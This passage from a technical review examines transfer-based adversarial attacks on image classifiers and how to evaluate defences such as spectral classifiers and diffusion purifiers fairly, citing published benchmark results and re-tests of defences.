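Momentum keeps a running total of past gradients, so that one unusual gradient cannot change the direction of the search. With a decay factor μ, often set to 1, the total at step t is

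$$M_t = \mu\, M_{t-1} + \frac{h_t}{\|h_t\|_1}$$

where $h_t$ is the gradient of the loss at that step. The image then moves according to the signs of $M_t$. The ℓ1 norm in the denominator is the sum of the absolute values, so every gradient enters the total at the same size.

Input transformations change the image before the surrogate processes it. One common method randomly resizes the image and pads its edges at every step, so the perturbation has to work on many versions of the image.

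Averaged gradients remove noise more directly. At each step, Wu and colleagues computed the gradient at m randomly disturbed copies of the image and followed the average:

$$G_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x L(x^t + \xi_i, y)$$

Each ξᵢ is a fresh sample of random noise. One experiment compared 100 ordinary steps with five steps that each averaged 20 gradients, so both attacks computed 100 gradients per image. For examples crafted on DenseNet-121 and tested on ResNet-152, averaging raised the success rate from 50.1% to 80.6%. It made almost no difference when the surrogate was LeNet, a small and less accurate network (30.8% against 31.7% on one target).

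Feature-level losses target the surrogate's hidden layers instead of its final output. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one that averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the input to find the features that belong to the object. The attack then disrupts those features because other models are likely to use them too.

Wang, Ge and colleagues tested these methods under the same conditions, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The targets were seven other classifiers and five defences. The averages below exclude ResNet-50's own results, which the published averages include.

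| Method | Main mechanism | Average success on 12 targets |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Repeated gradient steps | 22% |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 33% |
| DIM | Random resizing and padding | 46% |
| VMI-FGSM | Gradients from nearby points | 49% |
| BFA | Feature-level loss | 69% |
| MEF | Search for regions where the loss stays high | 76% |
| OPS | Many random transformations and disturbances | 90% |

Momentum is part of the DIM, VMI-FGSM and BFA attacks as well.

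Some of these methods suit the spectral classifier better than others. Averaging should help if the surrogate's gradient is noisy, because much of that noise is probably at right angles to the differences between an image and the others, and the weighted model barely responds to changes in those directions. Random resizing is less certain to help because the target compares images pixel by pixel, so moving a digit sideways sharply changes its distances to other images. If the surrogate has only one layer, a feature-level loss has to use that layer.

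### Unfair comparisons

Published claims that one transfer method beats another are often unreliable. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that several newer gradient methods did worse than VMI-FGSM. They also note that some papers compared input transformations only with gradient methods, which are usually weaker. They recommend comparing methods of the same type and reporting how much computation each takes.

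Their own table does not equalize computation either, because VMI-FGSM evaluates many gradients at each step and MI-FGSM evaluates one. Li and colleagues compared VMI-FGSM's underlying technique, and two others that average gradients, with simple baselines that used the same number of gradients per step on randomly altered copies of the input. The baselines were stronger in all three cases. Averaging may therefore account for most of the benefit, and a tester can add it to PGD in a few lines of code.

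A method's rank can also depend on the rest of the attack. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of the data. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, which combined it with momentum, DRA had the highest average success among methods that modify the surrogate. Li and colleagues combined it with random noise, missing patches, resizing, shifting and a form of momentum. The targets then kept 51.1% accuracy, compared with 35.7% when the same attack used an unmodified ResNet-50, so the attack worked better without DRA.

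Adding more transformations does not always help. Li and colleagues' best combination reduced average accuracy to 42.4% across ten surrogates. Adding two more methods, which rescale the image or blend it with another, weakened the attack, raising accuracy to between 43% and 44%. They suggest this happened because the altered inputs no longer resembled ordinary images. A tester should choose the combination using separate images, because settings tuned for photographs may not suit handwritten digits.

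### One attack on eight defences

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (July 2026) reported in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that transfer can be strong between models designed to resist attack. Their main experiment used eight purifiers, defences that try to remove an adversarial change before a classifier labels the image. They included simple filters, JPEG compression and five methods based on diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then reconstruct it. Some of these purifiers have no usable gradient, and others need too much memory to compute one, a problem similar to the spectral classifier's.

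The surrogate was a small diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps. The attack ran 40 steps of PGD through it at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, averaging the gradient over five random runs at each step. The test used 500 images that all the systems labelled correctly before the attack. The table compares this attack with ordinary PGD on the classifier without a purifier.

| Purifier | Ordinary PGD | PGD through the surrogate purifier |
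|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and filter | 32.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 91.2% |

The paper reports an average success rate of 80.4%, which includes the classifier without a purifier. For the eight purifiers alone, the average was 79.5%, compared with 16.5% for ordinary PGD. A tester who used only ordinary PGD would have greatly overestimated most of these defences.

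The choice of surrogate mattered a great deal. Examples made through the mean filter fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. Wang, Zheng and colleagues explain this with maps of the pixels each defence is sensitive to. A defence with a weak purifier is sensitive to many pixels, so an attack on it may rely on changes that a stronger purifier removes. The surrogate purifier left fewer such pixels, and they overlapped with those of the other defences.

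All eight systems and the surrogate used the same ResNet-50 classifier after the purifier, which probably made transfer easier, though the mean-filter result shows that a shared classifier does not guarantee it. Plain PGD attacks transferred between adversarially trained classifiers of four different designs only 5.8% of the time on average, and OPS did little better, at 5.9%. The study did not test transfer between different families of defence, such as from an adversarially trained network to the spectral classifier, so the 80.4% figure is a poor guide to that case.

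### Controls for distortion and a normalized rate

Wang, Zheng and colleagues used four controls to separate shared weaknesses from other causes of error:

- **Small budgets.** They used 4/255 for the main results. With an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate, the average success rate of OPS against other undefended classifiers fell from 71.9% at 16/255 to 14.3% at 4/255.
- **Targeted attacks.** General distortion can easily cause some error, but it rarely produces a particular wrong label. At 16/255, the targeted version of OPS succeeded only 11.7% of the time, and most other methods were close to zero.
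- **Mismatched robustness.** They tested transfer between an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. At 4/255, PGD succeeded 0.4% of the time from the ordinary network to the robust one and 5.6% in the other direction, so a shared design was not enough.
- **Images that every model labels correctly.** This prevents ordinary mistakes from counting as successes.

All four also apply to MNIST. For the second, the tester can record which wrong digit the target chooses. If the surrogate's and the target's errors were unrelated and evenly spread over the nine wrong digits, they would match about 11% of the time. A much higher rate suggests a shared weakness, although some pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9, are easy to confuse anyway.

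A low transfer rate may also mean that the target is hard to attack by any method. To allow for this, Wang, Zheng and colleagues divide the transfer success rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same target:

$$\text{normalized transfer rate} = \frac{\text{success rate of the transfer attack}}{\text{success rate of the direct attack}}$$

For example, PGD examples made on a robust Swin-B network fooled a robust ViT-B network 13.6% of the time. A direct attack on ViT-B succeeded 42.0% of the time, so the transfer attack was about a third as successful, with a normalized rate of 13.6/42.0 = 0.32.

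Dividing a transfer rate by the success rate of direct attacks on the same target can change a comparison. Examples from Swin-B fooled a robust ConvNeXt-B 2.2% of the time, while examples from ConvNeXt-B fooled Swin-B 5.0% of the time. But direct attacks succeeded 14.2% of the time on ConvNeXt-B and 32.4% on Swin-B, so both normalized rates are about 0.15, and the difference in transfer rates came from how hard each target was to attack.

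The formula requires the direct attack that a tester of the spectral classifier hoped to avoid, but a sample of images is enough for a rough estimate. Forty steps on 50 images, each in its own graph, take 2,000 eigenvector computations. At five seconds each on an H100, these take just under three hours. If the attack fools the classifier on 20 of the 50 images, the direct success rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If the direct attack is weak, which is a particular risk when the target's gradient is unreliable, the denominator will be too small and the normalized rate too high.

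### Weak examples and single surrogates

Before giving the examples to the target, the tester should measure the surrogate's accuracy on them. PGD should fool an undefended network on almost every image unless the budget is very small. If it does not, the search probably needs more steps or a different step size. Carlini and colleagues also recommend examples that the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence. The target's boundary may lie further away than the surrogate's, so the tester should keep raising the loss after the surrogate's label changes.

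Strong examples are hard to craft on an adversarially trained surrogate. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues still classified 89.3% of images correctly under their strongest PGD attack. If a target is about as accurate on the altered images, that is little evidence of robustness, because most of them didn't fool even the surrogate. Examples from a robust surrogate can still transfer. In tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, PGD fooled the robust ConvNeXt-B on only 14.2% of images, but the resulting examples fooled a robust ResNet-50 6.8% of the time, nearly as often as examples from two surrogates that were much easier to fool.

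Using only one surrogate is also risky. When Li and colleagues ran their strongest combined attack from each of ten surrogates, the other networks' average accuracy ranged from 33% to 59%, depending on the surrogate. A tester who used only the worst surrogate would have judged the models much more robust than a tester who used the best one.

Results from different surrogates should be combined image by image. Suppose examples from one surrogate fool the target on 12% of images and examples from another fool it on 10%. The target has then failed on between 12% and 22% of images, depending on the overlap, which can't be calculated from the two averages alone. Trying many surrogates does not exaggerate the target's weakness, because every misclassified example within the budget is a real failure. With five surrogates and 1,000 images, the spectral classifier needs 5,000 eigenvector computations,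 which take about seven hours on an H100.

The record for each example should include the size of the change, the surrogate's label and confidence, and the target's label before and after the change. It should also include the target's lead, which is the correct digit's score minus the highest other score. If a crafted change reduces this lead much more than random noise of the same size does, it has moved the image towards an error, even if the label has not changed.

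## What a transfer result proves

If a transferred example fools the target, the target has a weakness at that image, however the tester found the example. If the example fails, the tester has ruled out only one of the changes within the budget. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe the same asymmetry in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. An attacker needs one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does.

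A successful transfer proves a weakness only if the change is within the budget, a person would still give the image its original label, and the target processed the image as it would in use. If the spectral classifier makes an error when all 1,000 altered images are in one graph, that proves a weakness only against an attacker who controls all of them.

### An upper bound with no lower bound

Let $\delta_i^a$ be the change that attack a makes to image i. For any attack that stays within the budget,

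$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]}_{\text{robust accuracy}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta_i^a)=y_i\right]}_{\text{measured adversarial accuracy}}$$

The inequality holds for each image, because the minimum over all changes cannot exceed the value at one of them. It holds even for an attack that changes nothing, so the target's ordinary accuracy is also an upper bound. A transfer attack from a poor surrogate may give a bound that is only slightly lower.

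Suppose a classifier still labels 855 of 1,000 images correctly after a transfer attack. Its robust accuracy on those 1,000 images is then at most 85.5%, which refutes a claim of 90%, but it could still be as low as zero. A lower bound requires a proof that covers every change within the budget, and the theorems of Garg and colleagues do not provide such a proof for labels on MNIST.

### Obscurity

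Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave a name to the gap between the two quantities. They start from the true adversarial risk, the average loss when every input undergoes the worst change within the budget. An evaluation measures the average loss under one particular attack a instead. With ℓ for the loss and E for the average over the data,

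$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta,y)\right] \qquad R_a = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(x+\delta^a,y)\right] \qquad \text{obscurity to } a = R - R_a$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, obscurity is the measured adversarial accuracy minus the robust accuracy. This difference is never negative. In the example with two linear models, the target's obscurity to the transfer attack was the share of inputs with scores between 0.25 and 0.35.

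More test images do not reduce obscurity. Ordinary test error can come out too high or too low, and the discrepancy shrinks as the sample grows. But the risk measured against one attack is too low on average, however many images are used. A tester who runs a weak attack on a million images gets a precise estimate of the risk from that attack, which is lower than the risk from the strongest possible attack.

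Obscurity is as hard to compute as the true risk, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on it. For instance, one image defence that Uesato and colleagues tested kept 75% accuracy under a transfer attack and 0% under a direct one, so its obscurity to the transfer attack was 75 percentage points.

A model is called transparent if some efficient attack has low obscurity on it. Heavy computation can itself make a model obscure, because a longer search might turn up examples that the tester lacked the compute to find. This applies to the spectral classifier, which needs a new eigenvector computation for every altered image.

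### Would the test have found the examples?

Nobody can compute the true risk, so Uesato and colleagues suggest asking an easier question: if the model had adversarial examples, "would the adversarial evaluation detect these inputs?" A tester can often answer this from the attack's design before running it.

One test of an attack is whether it would find the worst change to an image if computation were unlimited. A direct search would find it with enough steps and restarts. A transfer attack with the same resources would find the worst change for the surrogate, which may not fool the target at all. Uesato and colleagues conclude that many transfer evaluations fail this test unless something guarantees that the two models are similar. Garg and colleagues had no such guarantee, since they trained their surrogate on the true labels and never fitted it to the spectral classifier.

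A passed transfer test is stronger evidence of robustness the more often a fragile target would fail it. Suppose a tester thinks there is an 80% chance that a target is fragile, and that a robust target would always pass. A pass lowers that 80% to 67% if a fragile target would fail half the time, to 29% if it would fail 90% of the time, and only to 78% if it would fail 10% of the time.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned the question into an experiment. They plant an adversarial example in a modified copy of the model and check whether the attack finds it. For a model that applies a linear classifier to features, the procedure for each test image is:

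1. Draw random points well inside the perturbation budget around the image, and others exactly at its limit.
2. Compute the model's features for all these points.
3. Train a new two-class linear classifier that separates the inner points from the outer ones without error.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the unaltered image.
5. Try about as many random changes as the attack made queries, to see how easy the task is.

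Every outer point is an adversarial example for the new classifier, so an attack that finds none is too weak to support a claim of robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, and 11 evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. Failing the test does not prove that a defence is fragile. Passing it is not conclusive either, because the planted examples may be easier to find than natural ones.

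The spectral classifier suits this test because it applies a linear classifier to 20 features. A linear classifier can separate 21 points in 20 dimensions however the tester labels them, unless the points all lie in one hyperplane. The tester could therefore use the image itself and 20 altered copies. Each eigenvector computation takes five seconds on an H100, so preparing the test for 50 images takes about 83 minutes. To test a transfer attack, the tester also has to train a new surrogate for each two-class problem, because the old examples were aimed at digits.

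The weighted model may make the test too easy. Longer random noise shrinks an image's features more, so the new classifier could separate the outer points by the size of their features alone. Almost any full-length change would then succeed. The tester could check for this with the random changes in step 5 and, if needed, make the task harder by drawing the inner points closer to the limit.

### The MNIST result

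Garg and colleagues crafted adversarial examples on their 200-unit network and tested both spectral classifiers on them. They plotted the accuracies and concluded that the weighted spectral classifier was more accurate than the unweighted one, and more accurate than the network once the perturbations were large enough.

The comparison with the network was unequal. The network faced examples that PGD had made against it, while the spectral classifiers faced examples made against a different model. Measured accuracy equals robust accuracy plus obscurity, so the spectral classifier's lead at any budget is

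$$\text{lead} = (\text{difference in robust accuracy}) + (\text{difference in obscurity})$$

The network's obscurity to PGD was probably small. Uesato and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and found that PGD failed but a gradient-free search succeeded on only 0.2% of images. Nobody has measured the spectral classifier's obscurity to the transfer attack. If it is larger than the spectral classifier's lead plus the network's obscurity to PGD, the network is more robust.

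In *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019) show how large the effect can be. They trained one CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training and another with a version that also blends pairs of images, then tested each network on its own adversarial examples and on the other's. The table gives the error rates.

| ℓ∞ budget | Standard network, own examples | Blended network, same examples | Blended network, own examples | Standard network, same examples |
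|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 28.5% | 17.1% | 25.6% | 21.1% |
| 5/255 | 43.7% | 25.0% | 45.0% | 28.1% |
| 10/255 | 74.7% | 48.7% | 78.5% | 44.4% |

At 10/255, the blended network appears 26 points more robust when the examples are made on the standard network, and the standard network appears 34 points more robust when they are made on the blended one. Both can't be true, and the networks differ by only 4 points when each is tested on examples made on itself. The false lead also grows with the perturbation budget, from 11 to 26 points in the first case and from 4 to 34 in the second. An unequal comparison might therefore produce a lead that appears only at large perturbations, like the one Garg and his co-authors observed, even between equally robust models.

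Some of the lead may also come from the network failing at perturbations larger than those used in its training. Adversarial training protects a network mainly within the perturbation budget used in training, and the paper gives the step size and number of steps but not that budget.

One remedy is to test both models on examples from a third. Lamb and colleagues had a third network, trained with another form of blending. On its examples at 10/255, the standard network misclassified 48.1% of images and the blended one 51.4%. Direct attacks produced a similar difference, 4 points in the same direction, but both error rates were about 27 points higher. Those three networks shared one architecture, however. A third neural network would probably resemble the 200-unit network more than the spectral classifier, so the comparison would still favour the spectral classifier. A direct attack on the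 spectral classifier, even on a small sample of images, would be fairer.

Garg and his co-authors acknowledged these limits. They wrote that "it may be possible to degrade this performance using stronger attacks", that adversarially trained convolutional networks might do better than their model, and that readers should treat the experiments "mainly as a proof of concept". One of the three NeurIPS reviewers praised their honesty about the paper's shortcomings, but none asked for a stronger attack.

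Garg and his co-authors' phrase "reasonably strong adversaries" is harder to defend, because the attack was reasonably strong against the network but its strength against the spectral classifier is unknown. They cited Athalye and colleagues' warning that defences can look robust only because their gradients are unusable. A year later, Carlini and colleagues wrote that a test without adaptive attacks is "of very limited utility".

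The experiment does show that twenty features computed without labels contain enough information for a linear classifier to recognize digits, including many that an attacker had altered to fool a neural network. The weighted classifier therefore does not share all of that network's weaknesses. At large perturbations, an attacker who had only that network and could not adapt the examples to the target would have had less success against the weighted classifier than against the network.

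The comparison between the two spectral classifiers is fairer, because both were tested on the same transferred examples. Garg and his co-authors suggest that the weighted graph did better because a threshold discards most of the information about distance. This is plausible, but the two classifiers may also differ in obscurity. Large changes of any kind also delete edges from the thresholded graph, so distortion may have caused its extra errors. The paper does not report a random-noise baseline, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

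### Reporting the result

An image should count as robust only if it survives every attack the tester tried. For a set of attacks 𝒜, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\;\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta_i^a)=y_i\right]$$

rather than the average accuracy under the single most successful attack. The average for one attack can only be higher, because it ignores images on which a different attack succeeded. AutoAttack, which combines several attacks in this way, is the standard tool of the RobustBench benchmark, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

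The set 𝒜 should include the unaltered image and the random-noise images. If the target mislabels an image before any attack, that image isn't robust. An example that succeeds at a small budget is also allowed at every larger one, so the tester should count it at those budgets too. Measured accuracy then can't rise as the budget grows.

The report should also give the target's accuracy on unaltered images. A classifier that labels every image as a 1 gets about a tenth of MNIST right at any perturbation budget, so a flat accuracy curve alone doesn't show that a classifier is good. Carlini and colleagues note that if attacks are rare and the errors they cause do little harm, robustness may not be worth even a small loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

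Random noise of the same length as the crafted changes belongs on the same plot. If noise fools the target on images that survive the transfer attack, the attack is missing easy errors. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying several hundred thousand random samples on each of about a hundred images. At 200,000 samples per image, this would take more than three years on one H100 for the spectral classifier. Trying one sample on each of 1,000 images takes about 83 minutes. This gives a baseline, but uses far too few samples to show that random noise cannot fool the target.

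Every percentage needs a sampling error. If a fraction p of n test images survives, the 95% margin is approximately

$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 95% margin of error for 1,000 images is 3.1 percentage points either way at 50% accuracy and 1.9 points at 90%. For 100 images at 50% accuracy, it is 9.8 points. This margin accounts only for the choice of test images and not for obscurity, so robust accuracy may lie far below the interval.

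When two models are tested on the same images, the tester should count the images on which they disagree. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, the spectral classifier is right and the network wrong on 90, and the network is right and the spectral classifier wrong on 60. The spectral classifier leads by 3 points, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. If we treated the two accuracies as separate samples near 50%, the margin of error would be 4.4 points and the lead would look like chance.

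An average also doesn't show which images are easiest to attack. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) gave 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label before adversarial training. They then searched for small changes to those images that would restore the original label. At a budget of 8/255, they succeeded on 91.1% of the images whose wrong label the network had learned, while their attack on ordinary images succeeded 36.8% of the time. The gap overstates the danger to ordinary images, because Jung and Szyller had chosen images close to a class boundary and pushed them back towards their true label.

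This audit would be hard to run on the spectral classifier. Its eigenvectors don't depend on the labels and its linear classifier has only 210 parameters, so it could hardly learn 100 wrong labels among 10,000. For each image, the tester can instead record the smallest budget at which any example fooled the target, then publish the whole distribution. These budgets are also upper limits, since a better attack might succeed with a smaller change.

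Good reporting does not make up for a weak attack. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found that the robustness figures for 13 defences published after the guidelines by Carlini and colleagues were inflated. Carlini and colleagues warn in those guidelines that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on their checklist.

### Transfer as a check on a gradient attack

Transferred examples can reveal a faulty direct attack. An attacker with full access to the target could also use any transferred example, so a good direct attack should succeed wherever transfer does. If PGD run on the target fails on images where transferred examples succeed, it has missed changes within its budget.

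Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks image by image. Suppose PGD fools the target on 30 of 50 images and transferred examples fool it on 20. If eight of those 20 are images on which PGD failed, the direct attack needs improving, even though its total is higher. The cause may be gradient masking, too few steps or a poor step size. On the unweighted spectral model, where PGD never moves the image, a single transferred success shows that PGD's failure was not evidence of robustness.

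A transfer attack that is weaker than the direct attack does not prove that the target's gradients are unmasked. Lamb and colleagues found that transferred examples were always weaker than direct ones against their networks, and concluded that the networks did not suffer from masked gradients. But transfer can also be weaker because the surrogate is poor. For example, a target might have a robust accuracy of 10%, but masked gradients limit PGD so that the target still classifies 60% of images correctly, while transfer from an unsuitable surrogate leaves 75%. The target passes the check because PGD beats transfer, yet PGD misses more than half of the images on which the target could be fooled. A worse surrogate would make the check even easier to pass.

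Gradient and transfer attacks can both miss a classifier's weakness. Uesato and colleagues argue that this happens with a defence that compresses each image before classifying it. A gradient-free search reduced that defence's accuracy to zero. Athalye and colleagues list black-box attacks outperforming white-box attacks as one of several signs of masked gradients, but caution that these signs may not cover every case.

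Lamb and colleagues had better evidence for their conclusion than the transfer comparison. Raising the number of PGD steps from 100 to 1,000 increased the error rates by less than 0.2 points, and a large enough budget brought them to 100%. Their surrogates also had the same architecture as the targets, which made the transfer check more demanding than usual. A small neural network is a much less suitable surrogate for the weighted spectral classifier, so even if a direct attack beat the transferred examples, the tester would still need other checks on the gradient, such as more steps, more restarts and a gradient-free search on a few images.

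## Image defences that failed once attacked directly

Several image defences kept much of their accuracy in their first tests but lost most of it when other researchers attacked them directly. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues re-tested four defences whose strongest original test had been a transfer attack. A similar dispute has since developed over diffusion purification, a defence whose gradient takes so much memory and computation that early evaluators approximated it.

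### Four defences re-tested in 2018

Each of the four defences alters an image before an ordinary classifier labels it. Uesato and colleagues first reproduced the transfer result, then attacked the whole system, including the alteration step.

| Defence | Surrogate in the transfer test | Accuracy, transfer attack | Accuracy, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level guided denoiser | Classifier without the denoiser | 75% | 0% |
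| PixelDefend | Classifier without PixelDefend | 75% | 10% |
| JPEG compression | Classifier without compression | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Average over 21 fixed resizings | 36% | 1% |

The PixelDefend figures are for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The others are for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, at 2/255.

The guided denoiser is a neural network trained to clean adversarial images so that the classifier's outputs on them match its outputs on the originals. It won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attacks designed without knowing which defence they would face. Its designers also reported a "white-box" test, but they crafted those examples on the classifier alone. The denoiser and classifier together form one differentiable network, which can be attacked directly, and ordinary PGD on that network reduced accuracy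 to zero. The transferred examples had failed because the surrogate had no denoiser, so PGD did not select for changes that would survive one. Uesato and colleagues mention an earlier MNIST study in which a classifier with a similar cleaning network was easier to attack directly than the classifier alone.

JPEG compression rounds numbers, so its gradient is useless to an attacker. Uesato and colleagues instead used SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates the slope from the target's outputs. The surrogate again lacked the preprocessing. The transferred examples reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% without compression, but compression undid enough of the changes to raise it to 15%.

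PixelDefend uses a generative model to estimate how probable an image is. It searches for a more probable image within 16/255 of the input and passes that image to the classifier. Its designers considered a gradient attack on the whole system impractical because the gradient shrinks almost to nothing as it passes back through the long search. The strongest attack they reported was FGSM on the classifier alone. SPSA needs no gradient, so the long search did not block it. Uesato and colleagues used a faster version of the search, so their figures may not match the original system exactly. They also warned that a longer attack might find more errors.

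PixelDefend also proposed using its generative model as a detector that flags improbable images. Uesato and colleagues set the detector to flag 1% of ordinary images, and it flagged 99.7% of adversarial examples made without knowledge of it. They then ran PGD to make the altered images probable under the model as well as misclassified, and the detector flagged none of them.

The random resizing defence resizes and pads each image at random. Its designers tested it with a surrogate that included this preprocessing, and attacked the average of 21 fixed patterns. Examples made this way can overfit to those patterns. Uesato and colleagues drew new random patterns at every step and followed the resulting gradients, which lowered accuracy from 36% to 1%.

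An adversarially trained network served as a control. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, so switching to a gradient-free attack did not lower its accuracy. The original evaluation of that defence had already included direct attacks on the network.

### A purifier with a hundred passes

DiffPure (2022) is a diffusion purifier. It adds noise to the image to mask the attacker's change, then removes the noise in small steps. The original version runs its diffusion network about 100 times before the classifier labels the result.

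The process is differentiable, but ordinary backpropagation has to store the network's internal values for all 100 passes. The designers avoided this with an adjoint method that approximates the gradient by solving an equation backwards. This differs from the adjoint method for eigenvectors, which is exact apart from solver error. The designers reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

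Gradient checkpointing gives the exact gradient with much less memory. Write $s_k$ for the image after k passes, $D_k$ for the kth pass and $z_k$ for the random noise it adds, so that $s_k = D_k(s_{k-1}, z_k)$. The attacker stores only the images and the noise, then works backwards:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_{k-1}} = \left(\frac{\partial D_k}{\partial s_{k-1}}\right)^{T} \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_k}$$

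With checkpointing, the attacker reruns one pass at each stage to recover its internal values, uses them and discards them. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, compared the memory and time this takes with ordinary backpropagation on a purifier with up to 1,500 steps. Ordinary backpropagation ran out of GPU memory beyond 150 steps. Checkpointing used a constant amount of memory but took about twice as long.

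*ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared several attacks on DiffPure. Most of these attacks average the gradient over several random runs at each step, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

| Attack on DiffPure, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gradient that treats purification as leaving the image unchanged (BPDA) | 81.4% |
| Adjoint method, as in the original evaluation | 71.3% |
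| Exact gradient, too few steps or random runs | 53.5% |
| Gradient through a simplified purification process | 51.1% |
| Exact gradient, 200 steps, 20 random runs per step | 45.8% |

Doubling the number of random runs gave 45.6%, and doubling the steps gave 46.2%. Both are within sampling error of the earlier 45.8%, so more runs or steps would probably not have strengthened this attack. In 2026, Du and colleagues obtained slightly lower figures, 42.8% and 41.8%, with two versions of PGD. On ImageNet at 4/255, with a standard ResNet-50 classifier behind the purifier, they measured 22%, while the DiffPure paper had reported 40.9%.

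The largest correction was to the reported accuracy of a purifier that uses an energy-based model, which assigns low values to realistic images. The purifier moves each image towards lower values over 1,500 random steps. Its designers had reported 54.9% accuracy under BPDA. Du and colleagues trained a version with smoother units so that its gradients would be usable. Its accuracy was 49.8% under BPDA but 6.1% when attacked with the exact gradient.

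### Wrong model or wrong gradient

Tests of the guided denoiser and DiffPure both overstated their robustness. The denoiser's test used accurate gradients from a different model, whereas DiffPure's used inaccurate gradients of the defended model itself. BPDA is closer to a transfer attack than the adjoint method is, because it runs the real purifier to get the cleaned image but then follows the gradient of the classifier alone.

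More attack steps do not reliably fix either problem. A transfer attack needs a surrogate that includes the defence, and an approximate gradient has to be checked against the exact one. Du and colleagues checked their checkpointed gradients this way, and the gradients matched ordinary backpropagation to within about one part in a million. Garg and colleagues' test of the spectral classifier was exposed to the denoiser's problem, a surrogate that omits the defence. A direct attack on the same classifier could run into DiffPure's problem, an inaccurate gradient, if it stopped the eigenvector solver early or replaced the eigenvalue fractions with a short series.

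Li, Sun and colleagues also ran transfer attacks on DiffPure, using the undefended classifier as the surrogate. The table compares a faster, five-pass version of DiffPure with the adversarially trained network that did best under direct attack in their study.

| Attack, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | DiffPure | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 93.3% |
| Transfer from an undefended classifier | 90.2% | 90.3% |
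| SPSA | 90.3% | 82.1% |
| Direct gradient attack | 42.2% | 70.7% |

The two defences scored about the same under the transfer attack but 28 points apart under a direct attack. SPSA ranked them in the wrong order. SPSA had broken PixelDefend, but DiffPure's outputs vary randomly between queries, which probably hid the small differences that SPSA measures. The July 2026 study of eight purifiers found that transfer attacks work much better against DiffPure when the surrogate has its own diffusion purifier.

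### What the attacker knows about the noise

DiffPure draws new noise every time it processes an image. The figures above assume that the attacker knows the model but not the noise it will draw. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, asked what happens if the attacker knows the noise too, for example by learning the seed of the random number generator. They used PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

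| Noise known to the attacker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.3% |
| Noise added to the image at the start | 45.4% |
| Noise added during the cleaning passes | 35.3% |
| All of it | 16.8% |

The 16.8% belongs to a purifier with a smaller network, although it is often presented as the latest step in DiffPure's decline from 70.6%. For that model, the fair comparison is with 47.3%. When the same attack was run without knowledge of the noise, DiffPure itself scored 56.0%, and a longer attack reduced this to 48.9%.

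*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) reports a similar drop. The purifier kept 71.9% accuracy under PGD with unknown noise, 59.3% when PGD averaged over random runs, and 23.7% when Liu and Wei fixed the noise during both the attack and the test. They regard only the last figure as genuine robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking. In their view, averaging over random runs is a transfer attack, because the attacker optimizes against the average of many purifiers and then faces a single one. Adversarial changes made for two different noise settings had an average correlation of 0.08. Averaging raised the correlation with the best attack on a given setting to 0.17, which is still low.

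Liu and colleagues disagree that the randomness only hides weaknesses. They gave an attacker 128 known noise settings and averaged the gradient over all of them. The resulting change to the image raised the loss much less than a change made for one known setting. This suggests that few changes work against all noise settings at once, so an attacker who cannot predict the noise faces a real obstacle. The evidence is limited because the experiment took one gradient step on each of 128 images.

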